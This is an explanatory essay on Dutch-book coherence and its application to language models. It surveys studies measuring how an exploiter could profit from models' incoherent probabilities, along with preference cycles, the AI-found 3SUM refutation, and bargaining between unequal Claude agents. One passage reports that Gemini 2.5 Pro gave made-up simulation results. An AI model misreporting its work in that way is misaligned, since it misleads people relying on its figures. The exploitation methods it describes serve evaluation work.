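Their model also fails to rule out some sure betting losses. It represents reasoning as adding conclusions to each world that the agent considers possible, without ever removing any. Suppose the agent begins with credence 0.7 in "not B". After the 100 steps, its credence in B is at least 0.9, but its credence in "not B" is still 0.7. An exploiter can then sell it both shares for at least £1.60 and pay out £1, for a profit of at least 60 pence. Even after finding the proof, the agent is open to the same loss, in a form that is easier to spot. To avoid this, it would also have to discard the worlds where B is both true and false, which might well lower its credence in A. People often lower their confidence in a theory this way when it turns out to imply something they find hard to believe.

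### Coherence as a matter of logic

Opponents of all these views think it doesn't matter who is betting. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* explains that if a set of bets is sure to win, or sure to lose, whichever claims are true, the prices cannot all have been fair. They were unfair before anyone noticed, just as beliefs can contradict each other before anyone derives the contradiction.

Mahtani's rule gives this view a precise test. It hides the meanings of the non-logical words, so a book must win under every interpretation of them. An exploiter then cannot use the race result or the fact that Carmichael is Ture, but can still use a proof, because a proof depends only on logical form. This answers the insider objection by separating the bookmaker's two kinds of knowledge. Every agent that violates the probability axioms fails the test, however long the proof that exposes it.

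The agent is also incoherent in the case of the multiplication if it prices at £1 each of the axioms and definitions that the calculation uses. A bet on the multiplication alone would not prove this, because the sentence might be false if "×" could mean anything. The exploiter therefore sells the agent one share in each axiom and definition, and buys a share in the multiplication for 50 pence. Under any interpretation that makes all the axioms and definitions true, the multiplication is also true, so the exploiter pays back what it received for them and gains 50 pence on the multiplication. Under any other interpretation, at least one of them is false, so the exploiter keeps at least £1 from those sales and loses at most 50 pence on the multiplication. It gains at least 50 pence either way.

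Calling an agent incoherent in this sense need not mean blaming it. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that coherence may be one ideal among several, and that following the evidence can conflict with it. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 that the multiplication is correct and has to post a price to an exploiter who knows the answer. If it posts 70 pence, it loses 30 pence if the multiplication is correct and 70 pence if it is not, so by its own credence its expected loss is 42 pence. If it posts £1, it loses nothing or £1, and its expected loss is 30 pence. Posting £1 gives the lower expected loss, but being certain that the multiplication is correct would go beyond the agent's evidence.

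Declan Smithies holds that rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about empirical matters. Pettigrew quotes this thesis and derives the same requirement for ideal agents. If reasoning uses none of an agent's resources, it follows from Good's theorem that the agent should work everything out, but gathering all the evidence may still take more resources than it is worth. For agents whose reasoning does use resources, this asymmetry between logical and empirical omniscience disappears.

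### Learning from losses

Abram Demski fully accepts the insider objection and sees no difference in principle between logical and empirical mistakes. An agent that has measured two sides of a right triangle can calculate the third, but an exploiter who has already done so has an advantage much like inside information. Demski proposes requiring an agent to learn from logical mistakes as it does from empirical ones, so that its total losses are limited, rather than requiring it never to accept a Dutch book.

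Suppose a visitor brings an agent a new mathematical sentence every day, and the agent has credence 0.5 in each. The visitor offers either to buy a share that pays £1 if the sentence is true, at 55 pence, or to sell one at 45 pence. The agent gains 5 pence a day on average if the visitor is guessing, but loses 45 pence a day if the visitor always knows the answer. The agent initially thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the visitor knows. Each loss doubles the odds of that, and trading is worthwhile only while the probability is below 10 percent. After seven losses the probability is about 11 percent, so the agent stops, having lost £3.15. Starting from 1 chance in a million, it would have stopped after 17 losses, or £7.65.

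An agent that began with a probability of 20 percent would never have traded. For Demski, the only difference between an exploiter we learn to avoid and one we avoid on logical grounds from the beginning is that in the second case we already gave enough weight to the possibility of losing. The agent that missed the 100-step proof is therefore not at fault for losing 60 pence once, but it would be if it kept making the same trade.

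The agent in this example never learns how the visitor finds the answers. It protects itself from a stronger reasoner by tracking the results of their bets and refusing to bet further. A logical inductor can't refuse, because it has to trade at its posted prices. The agent's protection can fail if the stakes vary, since a visitor could deliberately lose a few small bets to look like a guesser and then propose a very large one.

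Demski has also considered a mechanical version of Hacking's standard, in which a program searches for contradictions for a limited time. If it finds that two sentences contradict each other, the agent's price for "one or the other" must equal the sum of their prices. Demski left open whether rules of this kind, which link at most two sentences at a time, exclude every Dutch book that the search results reveal. They do not, because they would allow a price of 90 pence for each of the three claims about the rain and the match even after the search found that the claims can't all be true.

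A bet on a mathematical claim may also never pay. Suppose a share pays £1 only when somebody proves the claim, and an agent prices two incompatible conjectures at 30 pence each and "one or the other" at 80. In the usual Dutch book, the exploiter sells the agent the combined claim for 80 pence and buys the two conjectures for 60. But if somebody proves the combined claim without settling which conjecture is true, the exploiter owes £1 and collects nothing. The exploiter can still profit from the opposite mistake. If the agent prices the combined claim at 40 pence, the exploiter can safely buy it and sell the two conjectures for 60, because a proof of either conjecture also proves the combined claim.

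### Refusing to bet

An agent can also refuse a bet the first time someone offers it, or quote different prices for buying and selling. Peter Walley built a general theory of this in the 1990s, in which an agent has a highest price at which it will buy a share and a lowest price at which it will sell one. Between the two it does nothing. (A small gap is natural even without exploiters. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a seller gets money now and may pay out later, while a buyer has to wait.)

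Alan, who had credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation, lost 10 pence when he bought both shares. If he buys at 5 pence below his credences, he pays 55 and 45 pence, a total of £1, and no longer faces a sure loss. In general, suppose some coherent set of prices lies within d of an agent's credences. The agent can then avoid every Dutch book by buying at d below each credence and selling at d above. Each trade is at least as good for the agent as the same trade at the coherent prices, and trades at coherent prices can't produce a sure loss.

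This protects the agent however much computing power the exploiter has, but the agent has to know d, which is NP-hard to calculate in general. For the multiplication, the only coherent price is £1 and the agent's credence is 0.5, so d is 50 pence. The agent would have to buy at zero and sell at £1, which amounts to refusing to bet.

Wide gaps between buying and selling prices drive away harmless customers as well as exploiters. Suppose 100 people a day each want to trade one share in a different mathematical sentence. Half of the sentences are true, and the agent has credence 0.5 in each. Ten people know whether their sentence is true. The other 90 don't, are as likely to buy as to sell, and will accept a price up to 10 pence worse than 50 pence.

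| Agent buys at | Agent sells at | Average gain from the 90 | Loss to the 10 | Average daily result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50p | 50p | £0 | £5.00 | −£5.00 |
| 45p | 55p | £4.50 | £4.50 | £0 |
| 40p | 60p | £9.00 | £4.00 | +£5.00 |
| 35p | 65p | £0 | £3.50 | −£3.50 |
| £0 | £1 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

If this agent refused every bet to be completely safe, it would give up the £5 a day that it could make by buying at 40 pence and selling at 60. At 35 and 65 it would lose money, because only the people who know the answers would still trade. If more than 20 of the 100 knew the answers, no prices would make a profit and the agent should refuse everyone.

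The agent can also treat an offer as evidence. The people who know the answers buy only true sentences, while the others buy true and false ones equally often. Out of every 100 people who offer to buy, 55 are asking about a true sentence, so an offer to buy should raise the agent's credence to 0.55. An offer to sell should lower it to 0.45. These are the prices at which the agent breaks even in the table. In Walley's theory, a gap between buying and selling prices can mean that the agent has no exact credence. Here the agent has one and still quotes two prices, because an offer to buy is different evidence from an offer to sell.

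A reasoner can't always refuse to bet. *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* points out that people can decline wagers in real life, but that every decision can be seen as a forced choice among sets of wagers. An engineer who must decide by Friday whether to close a bridge, but can't finish calculating whether it is safe by then, takes a risk either way.

Forced choices can also produce a sure loss without anyone placing a bet. Suppose Alan must choose between 58 pence and a share in "all whales are mammals", then between 48 pence and a share in "not all whales are mammals". His credences in the two claims are 0.6 and 0.5, so he takes both shares and ends up with £1 instead of the £1.06 he would have had in cash.

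Separate buying and selling prices don't solve this problem. When Alan must choose between cash and a share in a claim, he takes the cash if it is above a certain amount and the share if it is below, so his two prices become one. If his amounts for a claim and its negation don't add up to £1, a suitable pair of choices costs him money for certain. The agent that hasn't done the multiplication also loses. Offered 55 pence or a share in the sentence, it takes the 55 pence and misses the £1 the share would have paid.

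## Measured exploitability of language models

A language model will give a probability for almost any claim, so researchers can treat its answers as betting prices and calculate how much an exploiter could win. Several groups did this in 2026. The profits they calculated were hypothetical, because the models had no money and nobody placed the bets.

### Prices for stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and measured their incoherence by the profit it would guarantee an exploiter. They used 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular day in late 2025. The model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns, but not its name, and gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in a stated range. Four basic ranges combine into 14 claims, excluding the impossible one and the certain one. The model assessed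 each claim in a separate session. Across all variations, the study collected 365,100 answers.

The mean guaranteed profit per unit of stake ranged from 0.0021 against GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2. Since guaranteed profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent prices, GPT-OSS-120B's prices were on average about a fifth of a percentage point from coherence, and Mistral's were about 20 points away. Rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005. Random variation also explains little, since GPT-OSS-120B answered 95 percent of the questions the same way all five times.

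The 14 claims about one day have only four possible worlds, so a computer finds the best Dutch book almost instantly. A low score therefore bounds only the profit of an exploiter confined to those claims. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks and added 16 claims about how both would move, the mean guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024, more than GPT-OSS-120B's entire baseline.

Adding claims can never lower the guaranteed profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight claims that differed only in how closely the claims were linked. A linked set might contain "stock A falls sharply" and four claims that each combine that fall with a different way stock B could move on the same day. The prices of those four claims must add up to the price of the first. Linked sets gave the exploiter a guaranteed profit 0.0010 higher than loosely related sets when the claims covered two stocks,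 and 0.0021 higher when they covered two days.

Models with more coherent prices also forecast better. The rank correlation between guaranteed profit and the Brier score was 0.91. The profits differed by a factor of about 100, but the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The actual returns may have been in some models' training data, which would distort their accuracy scores.

According to Andrews and Sarkar, Paleka and colleagues had already found a link between coherence and accuracy in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Both studies measure incoherence by what an arbitrageur could win, but Paleka and colleagues checked selected relations between forecasts, whereas Andrews and Sarkar search for the best book on the whole list. Paleka and colleagues also showed that incoherent forecasts can be improved, on average across the events, whatever the outcomes.

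Kato draws a firmer conclusion about accuracy without knowing any outcomes. A bettor decides in advance how much to buy or sell at each price, then calculates the profit in each case as if the outcomes were the worst possible for the bettor. If the average profit is still positive, the predictor's average calibration error must be at least that large, because the real profit can't be lower than the worst case and can't exceed the calibration error. Kato applied this to four predictors on two data sets. One of the eight pairs failed a pilot test, and the other seven gave lower bounds between 0.029 and 0.194. One predictor was a commercial model whose documentation describes it as calibrated. In an earlier audit that Kato cites, the model was asked separately about three mutually exclusive labels, and its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average.

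### Separate conversations

Much of the exploiter's profit came from opening a new session for each question. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 claims to GPT-OSS-120B in a single query, the guaranteed profit fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce. Asking about a claim and its negation together also improved the model's prices, but pairing less closely related claims made them worse.

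Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same pattern with questions about future events. They tested three models on 30 scenarios. Ten paired a claim with its negation, ten paired two wordings of one claim, and ten used a series of six claims in which one of every two adjacent claims implied the other. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and scenario type.

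Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35 percent chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88 percent chance that it would not. An exploiter could sell the model a £1 bet on each outcome for £1.23 in total and pay out only £1. The model also gave a 60 percent chance that Russia would control at least 70 percent of the Donbas at the end of October and an 80 percent chance that it would control at least 75 percent, even though the second outcome implies the first.

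When the questions came one after another in the same chat, the share of scenarios with a Dutch book fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues counted every violation equally, however small, reasoning that an exploiter can always raise the stakes, so their rates don't show how far apart the prices were. Each series of six claims also has 15 pairs that could be in the wrong order, which makes at least one violation more likely.

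A model that is coherent within one conversation is still vulnerable to an exploiter who can start another one. Filbry and colleagues recommend that systems for scientific work keep an explicit record of the model's beliefs from one conversation to the next.

The exploiter also writes the questions, so it can change the prices by adding irrelevant remarks. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most notes increased the incoherence, some about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one in which a self-described novice guessed "around 70%". Even if optimism is weak evidence about the stock, the probabilities should stay consistent with each other. Telling the model to start by counting past returns in each range also made its prices less coherent, but giving it the counts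 made them more coherent.

### Two phrasings of one question

Dragonevskiy argued that a model trained on authors who disagree will price the same claim differently in different styles, and tested for this in four small open models. Some questions were about real facts, such as which of two mountains is higher, and others were about invented ones. Each model answered questions in several formats, including Russian yes-or-no and English true-or-false.

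Before the experiment, Dragonevskiy decided that the incoherence would be too small to justify the project if the median guaranteed profit within a format was below 0.05 for every model. All four medians fell below this threshold, which Dragonevskiy had recorded in dated project files, not with an outside registry. The results for bets across two formats come from a later analysis of the same data.

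| Model | Median profit within a format | Mean profit across two formats | Claims with cross-format profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

In a cross-format bet, the exploiter buys half a share at the lower price and sells half a share at the higher one, so the profit is half the difference. A profit above 0.25 means the model's two prices for the same claim were more than 50 pence apart. The medians and means are not directly comparable, because a median may not reflect a minority of very bad prices.

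The largest model's incoherent prices were concentrated in a few subjects. Its prices for claims about capital cities and people's ages were almost perfectly coherent. But for claims about mountain heights and river lengths, the median profit from negations and rephrasings was 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5.

Some of the coherence within a format turned out to be overconfidence. A model that prices every claim at £1 gives two wordings of a claim the same price, and its prices for A, B and "A and B" are consistent. Only asking it to price a negation would reveal the incoherence. Dragonevskiy later measured how close the prices were to 0 or 1 and found that the 3B and 7B Qwen models were nearly certain about almost everything, so their low scores don't show that larger models reason more coherently. SmolLM3, by contrast, was much more confident about real facts than about invented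 ones.

The measurements can also go wrong. In the first run, one answer option was a Cyrillic letter that begins the Russian word for "true", which reversed some of the answers. Dragonevskiy discovered the fault because the bets across formats were suspiciously profitable, and discarded the run.

### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest Qwen model to answer factual questions while penalizing it for an exploiter's profit. The exploiter could combine the model's prices for a claim and its negation, or its prices for the same claim in two formats. Over four runs, the median profit from claim-negation pairs fell from 0.237 to 0.003. Training on the factual questions without the penalty raised it to 0.331.

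In half of the penalized runs, accuracy on questions that required chaining two comparisons fell to chance. In some of these runs, every price settled at 0.5, while in others the prices were extreme and consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. Both outcomes satisfy the penalty because coherent prices can still be wrong.

A second experiment also penalized the squared error on claims whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs met the stability standard, and accuracy on new facts was 0.848, compared with 0.832 for training on the facts alone. A later ablation removed the bettor and kept the squared-error penalty to see which of the two was responsible for these results.

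| Training | Median profit from negations | Mean profit across formats |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and squared error | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, squared error and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The squared-error penalty accounts for part of the improvement on negations, since a model that learns a claim is true also learns that its negation is false. All of the improvement in prices across formats came from the bettor.

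The protection was greatest against the kinds of bet used in training. In the first experiment, the profit from bets on "A and B", which the training bettor could not make, ended at 0.069, almost where it began. Bets on chains of comparisons became less profitable even though they were not part of the training. Dragonevskiy also repeated the experiment with another model, Phi-3.5-mini, and tried a Russian phrase for negation that had never appeared in training. The median profit rose from less than 0.00001 with the familiar phrase to 0.005 with the new one, far below the 0.126 for a model trained without the bettor.

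Training a larger model was less reliable. With the 7B Qwen model, the profit from negations fell to zero, but in one run in four, accuracy on facts fell to 51 percent. This did not happen in four more runs with different penalty weights, but four runs are too few to show that the new weights prevent it. In another test, a small neural network had to find profitable bets among four genuine books and four worthless ones, without being told which were which. It learned to put 75 percent of its stakes on the genuine books, and training the smallest model against it worked about as well as training against the exact exploiter. All of these bets came from templates, and nobody has yet tested the method on ordinary text.

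An alternative that takes less compute is to leave the model unchanged and move its prices to the nearest coherent ones. Dragonevskiy found that this raised accuracy from 52.7 to 61.2 percent on claims paired with their negations, but lowered it from 50.0 to 46.8 percent on claims asked in two formats. The adjustment can reduce squared error and still produce more wrong answers. Suppose a model prices a true claim at 0.55 in one format and 0.35 in the other. Moving both prices to 0.45 reduces the total squared error from 0.625 to 0.605, but both prices are now below 0.5, so the model gets the claim wrong in both formats instead of one.

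### Losses when a model updates

An agent's prices can be coherent today and still conflict with the way it will revise them. Suppose an agent prices a share in rain at 70 pence. Tomorrow it will read a barometer, and it considers a low reading and a high one equally likely. After a low reading it would price rain at 70 pence, and after a high one at 30, so by its own lights the average later price is 50. An exploiter can profit from the difference:

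1. Today, it sells the agent a share in rain for 70 pence.
2. It also pays the agent 50 pence for a promise to hand over, tomorrow, whatever the agent's price for rain then is.
3. Tomorrow, the agent hands over that sum, and the exploiter uses it to buy a share in rain from the agent.

The agent now owns one share in rain and owes another. The two cancel, leaving it with a loss of 20 pence. This exploiter needs to know only how the agent revises its prices, whereas the one who foresaw the clouds at the cricket had information that the agent lacked.

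Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculate the largest such loss for an agent that starts with £1 and must always hold enough money to cover the most it could owe on what it has sold. This loss is D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth, where D is the total variation distance between the agent's current prediction and its expected future prediction (the largest difference between their probabilities for any event). In the example, D is 0.2, so the exploiter trades five sixths of a share and the agent loses a sixth of its money, about 17 pence.

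No exploiter can do better, which can be shown by averaging the agent's final wealth using its own probabilities for the news and its own later prices. Bets on the news, and trades made after it, average to zero. Only today's bets on rain can lose money on average, and they lose at most D times the gap between their best and worst payoffs. If the sure loss is L, the rule about covering debts limits that gap to 1 − L. So L is at most D(1 − L), which means L is at most D/(1 + D). Even if the two predictions completely disagree (D = 1), the agent loses at most half its money.

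Reason and colleagues ran their experiments on statistical models and predictors for tabular data, not language models. They compared the systematic shift in a model's predictions with how much the predictions vary with the news. They did not estimate D, which is hard to estimate without bias from a limited number of updates. They also ran a betting test in which a tester stakes money on the shift continuing. If the model is coherent, these bets are fair, so the tester has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying the money by 20. Exact Bayesian methods never failed this test.

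Coherence across updates was not associated with accuracy, unlike coherence across claims in the stock-return study. Some version of TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, made the most accurate predictions on seven of eight data sets. Yet on every classification data set, TabPFN's systematic shift by this measure was at least ten times that of a Bayesian approximation that was usually less accurate.

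The shift also affected decisions. Two formulas for the value of new data agree for any coherent model, but across eight approximate models they led to different choices of data in 26 to 80 percent of cases. The loss from a wrong choice depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

How much a language model computes before answering greatly affects how it updates its probabilities. Filbry and colleagues gave models invented proteins, the exact probabilities of each measurement, and a result. In one case with four initially equally likely proteins, Bayes' rule gives 0.967 to one protein and 0.033 to another. Gemma 4 31B, answering immediately, gave them 0.643 and 0.357. An exploiter who did the calculation could charge the model about 36 pence for a bet that pays £1 if the second protein is the correct one. The bet would pay out 3.3 percent of the time, so the exploiter would make an average profit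 of 32 pence. With its reasoning mode on, the model gave exactly the right probabilities.

A harder version had no formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the simulation correctly but could not run it, and reported made-up results. It gave a probability of 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and gave 0.266.

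### Cycles in choices

Tests of language models' preferences have found both cycles and choices that depend on how the options are presented. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a data set of human preferences between long answers to questions, includes a test of models as judges. GPT-4o's preferences among three answers formed a cycle 4.7 percent of the time, Llama-4's 12.2 percent and Gemini-2.5's 15.3 percent. Deciding each comparison by coin toss would produce a cycle at least 25 percent of the time.

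The usual explanation for inconsistent choices is that a model has one ranking and makes random errors. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this on seven open models by asking many times about every pair of items in lists of 50. One list came from dilemmas in which a runaway car must kill one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

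Suppose a model's choices come from one ranking plus independent errors. If it picks A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent, it must pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time. In nearly every test, including tests on facts such as city populations, the models broke this rule by more than chance could explain. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and option order fixed. But a model that picked A over C 65 percent of the time would break the rule without creating a cycle, so the result doesn't show how many money pumps are available.

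Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers mix several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose a model follows each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time. It then picks A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Their fitted mixtures needed nearly five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the car dilemmas and only one for Gemma 4 31B.

Choices between investments look more consistent. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered 12 models pairs of portfolios with stated returns and risks, and found few or no preference cycles. But moving an option within the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the other two. These effects changed the model's choice only when it was nearly indifferent.

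That might still be enough for a pump with only two options. If a model favors whichever option comes first, an exploiter could list B first when offering to swap A for B, then A first when offering to swap back, charging a small fee each time. The fee would have to be small enough not to outweigh the order effect, and none of these tests included a fee.

Buchanan and Foster warn that someone could use a model's cyclic choices to take money from its owner, but it is unclear whether anyone has run a money pump on a language model. A 2025 chapter by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, proposes ways to repair such weaknesses. The money pump index that Kader estimates for shoppers requires purchases at known prices, while most tests of models record only which option the model picks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that some newer training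 methods no longer assume that preferences are free of cycles, and that no study had yet run economists' consistency tests on the resulting models.

An exploiter might not need a cycle in the model's usual preferences. If a model chooses partly at random and has no memory of earlier sessions, an exploiter can repeat a refused offer in new sessions until the model accepts it. As long as the model has some chance of accepting each swap and its fee, the exploiter can eventually lead it back to the option it started with.

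## AI systems dealing with more capable counterparties

Incoherence in today's language models is easy to find, often just by asking a model about a claim and its negation in separate chats. Developers have good reason to remove such obvious faults. But even after testers can no longer find mistakes in a system, a more capable counterparty may still find some.

### Coherent as far as people can tell

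The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the explanatory essay website Arbital, that people should not expect to foresee any particular large incoherence in a highly optimized system. His argument has three main premises.

1. Incoherence costs an agent something it wants. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose might spend $150 on three taxi rides and end up where they started.
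2. Whatever shapes the agent, such as training, its programmers or its own changes to itself, tends to remove costly behavior when a better alternative is cheap to compute.
3. An incoherence that people can predict in advance is cheap to compute, so an advanced agent can find it too. If it is large enough for people to care about, it is worth removing.

Another predictable loss comes from the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9 percent chance of $5 million to a 10 percent chance of $1 million. Suppose two ten-sided dice are rolled one after the other to give a number from 00 to 99, with the first die giving the tens digit. A switch starts at A, which pays $1 million on 90 to 99, and can be moved to B, which pays $5 million on 91 to 99. Before the roll, someone with these preferences pays a penny to move the switch to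 B. If the first die shows a 9, A now guarantees $1 million, so they pay another penny to move it back. Whatever the dice show, they end up a penny or two poorer than if they had left the switch alone.

Yudkowsky does not expect advanced agents to be fully coherent, because that would take too much computation. For example, an agent might give a theorem a low probability, and later give a higher probability to "the theorem and this lemma are both true", because the lemma suggests a proof. Someone could see the inconsistency afterwards by comparing the two answers, and Yudkowsky claims only that people couldn't have predicted it.

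The third premise compares the agent with people. It fails when a counterparty has much more computing power than the agent, because the counterparty may easily find an incoherence that the agent lacked the resources to look for. The agent could then appear coherent to everyone who tests it and still lose steadily to a stronger system, just as an exploiter who links four claims can profit from prices that are safe from those who link three. The second premise also depends on which counterparties the agent has met. When Dragonevskiy trained a small model against a bettor that could not bet on "A and B", the profit available from such bets hardly changed.

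Yudkowsky lists other ways the argument could fail. Some incoherence may not harm the agent, and training may fail to remove a particular kind. A system might also become powerful by running fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware, without improving itself. Elsewhere, he estimated a 75 percent probability that any AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival would have undergone strong, general optimization.

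Another objection is that any behavior may count as coherent. Rohin Shah pointed out that any behavior maximizes some utility function, since the taxi passenger may like going in circles. Richard Ngo developed this by distinguishing preferences about the state of the world at each moment from preferences about whole histories. If preferences are about momentary states, the taxi rides are incoherent, but the theory can't describe someone who wants to play a song all the way through, because the final moment doesn't show whether they played the rest. If preferences are about whole histories, every sequence of actions is coherent. Even on the first view, nobody returns to exactly the same state, since the passenger gets back to Berkeley older and with memories of the trip. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor basis for predicting what real systems will do.

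Wei Dai suggested repairing the argument by counting two histories as the same outcome if no optimization process in the world is likely to care about the difference. Under this rule, an agent that twitches at random can't be maximizing a preference for that exact sequence of twitches. But Dai was unsure what larger conclusion Yudkowsky wanted to draw, and Ngo replied that the repaired argument rests on facts about what people build, and that the coherence theorems add little to those facts.

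Ngo's objection is a strong one against inferring coherence from intelligence. It matters less when an AI system trades on an owner's behalf, because its trades can then be judged by whether the owner gains or loses money. The owner loses $150 on the taxi rides even if the system enjoyed them.

### The 3SUM hypothesis

In October 2026, an AI model found a proof that overturned the 3SUM hypothesis, which most specialists had believed. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero, as −7, 3 and 4 do. Checking every triple in a list of n numbers takes about n³ steps. Sorting the list and then, for each number, searching inwards from both ends for two others that cancel it takes about n² steps in total. According to the hypothesis, no method can improve on the exponent 2, even slightly.

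Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note from two years earlier in which the computer scientist Bill Gasarch described the 3SUM hypothesis as "widely believed". His main evidence was that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method. He also acknowledged that the hypothesis lacked one kind of support that P ≠ NP has, because no theorem made 3SUM as central to other problems as satisfiability is to NP.

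*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM hypothesis with a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. An internal Anthropic model found the original proof, Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it, and Claude verified the main results in the proof assistant Lean. The speedup has almost no practical value, because even ignoring constant factors, a list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the new method was twice as fast as the old one. But even the smallest improvement in the exponent would settle a bet on the hypothesis.

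Before the proof appeared, 5 pence would have been a reasonable price for a share in "the 3SUM hypothesis is false". Someone who already had the proof could have bought shares at that price, published the proof and collected £1 on each. Since the claim was true in every possible world, this would have been a Dutch book made of a single bet, like the one on the long multiplication. The buyer would have needed no private facts about the world. The new method adapts an algorithm Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and most of the steps connecting it to 3SUM were already in print.

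The proof also refuted the hypothesis that finding the shortest route between every two points in a network takes about n³ steps. Researchers already knew that if this problem or any of several others, such as finding a network's radius, has a method with an exponent below 3, they all do. Someone with the proof could therefore have won other bets by buying shares in the claim that each of these problems has such a method.

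A trader who knew only about these equivalences could also have profited, but only if the prices differed. If "shortest routes have a faster method" cost 5 pence and the matching claim about the radius cost 8, the trader could buy the first, sell the second and make a certain profit of 3 pence. People can find and remove that kind of incoherence, but equal prices would not have protected anyone from the person with the proof.

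No one is known to have placed such a bet, but the opportunity may not have required an unreleased model. Vassilevska Williams and a student, Shyan Akmal, had tried a similar approach years earlier with different algebraic ingredients. After the result appeared, Vassilevska Williams gave two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Akmal's 2023 notes, Coppersmith's paper and the statement of some related conjectures. Both models refuted the conjectures in under half an hour. With one more prompt, each found the last step needed to refute the 3SUM hypothesis. Each model did this only once, but without the notes, both failed to refute even the conjectures in all three attempts.

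Gasarch now suggests conjecturing that no algorithm for 3SUM has a running-time exponent below 1.5, at least until an AI finds one with a slightly lower exponent. Anyone setting odds on the new conjecture should consider that a counterparty who offers to bet against it at long odds may have a proof that it is false.

### Bargaining between unequal models

Experiments with AI traders of unequal ability have mostly involved ordinary haggling. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first asked each person what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents, each with a $100 budget, then bargained without consulting the employees.

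Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each agent had a 50% chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, a seller using Opus received $2.68 more on average than one using Haiku, and a buyer using Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Some of the advantage may come from Opus choosing better trading partners, because the experiment assigned models, but not deals, at random.

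The owners who did worse seem not to have noticed. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, participants gave deals made by Haiku an average of 4.06 and deals made by Opus 4.05. Participants also ranked their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance.

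*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports a similar result for simulated consumer purchases. Models with more parameters won bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, and the seller's model affected the outcome more than the buyer's.

More capable models can also increase the total gain instead of just taking a larger share. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, flagship models reached 98.9 percent of an efficiency benchmark, while the least capable group reached 91.0 percent. But the flagship models took longer to agree. With a penalty for delay, the slowest of them, Qwen3-Max, scored only 50.8 percent, below every model in the least capable group.

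A model's size does not always predict how well it bargains. In the simulated house sales of *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the very small GPT-4.1-nano often captured the entire gain as a seller, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly even when the situation favored it. Some models kept settling at $225,000 however strong their position was, so a counterparty who knew this would have little reason to offer them better terms.

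More information can be a disadvantage. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested bargaining in which only one side was fully informed. The table shows the seller's gain minus the buyer's on a normalized scale.

| Model | Only the seller is informed | Only the buyer is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.41 | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.41 | +0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.33 | +0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
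| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.17 | +0.30 |

The informed side did worse in every case. One possible reason is honesty, since a seller who admits a car's faults can't charge as much for it. In the theory of Dutch books, extra knowledge never hurts an exploiter, who can always ignore it, but these models did not use their knowledge as an exploiter would.

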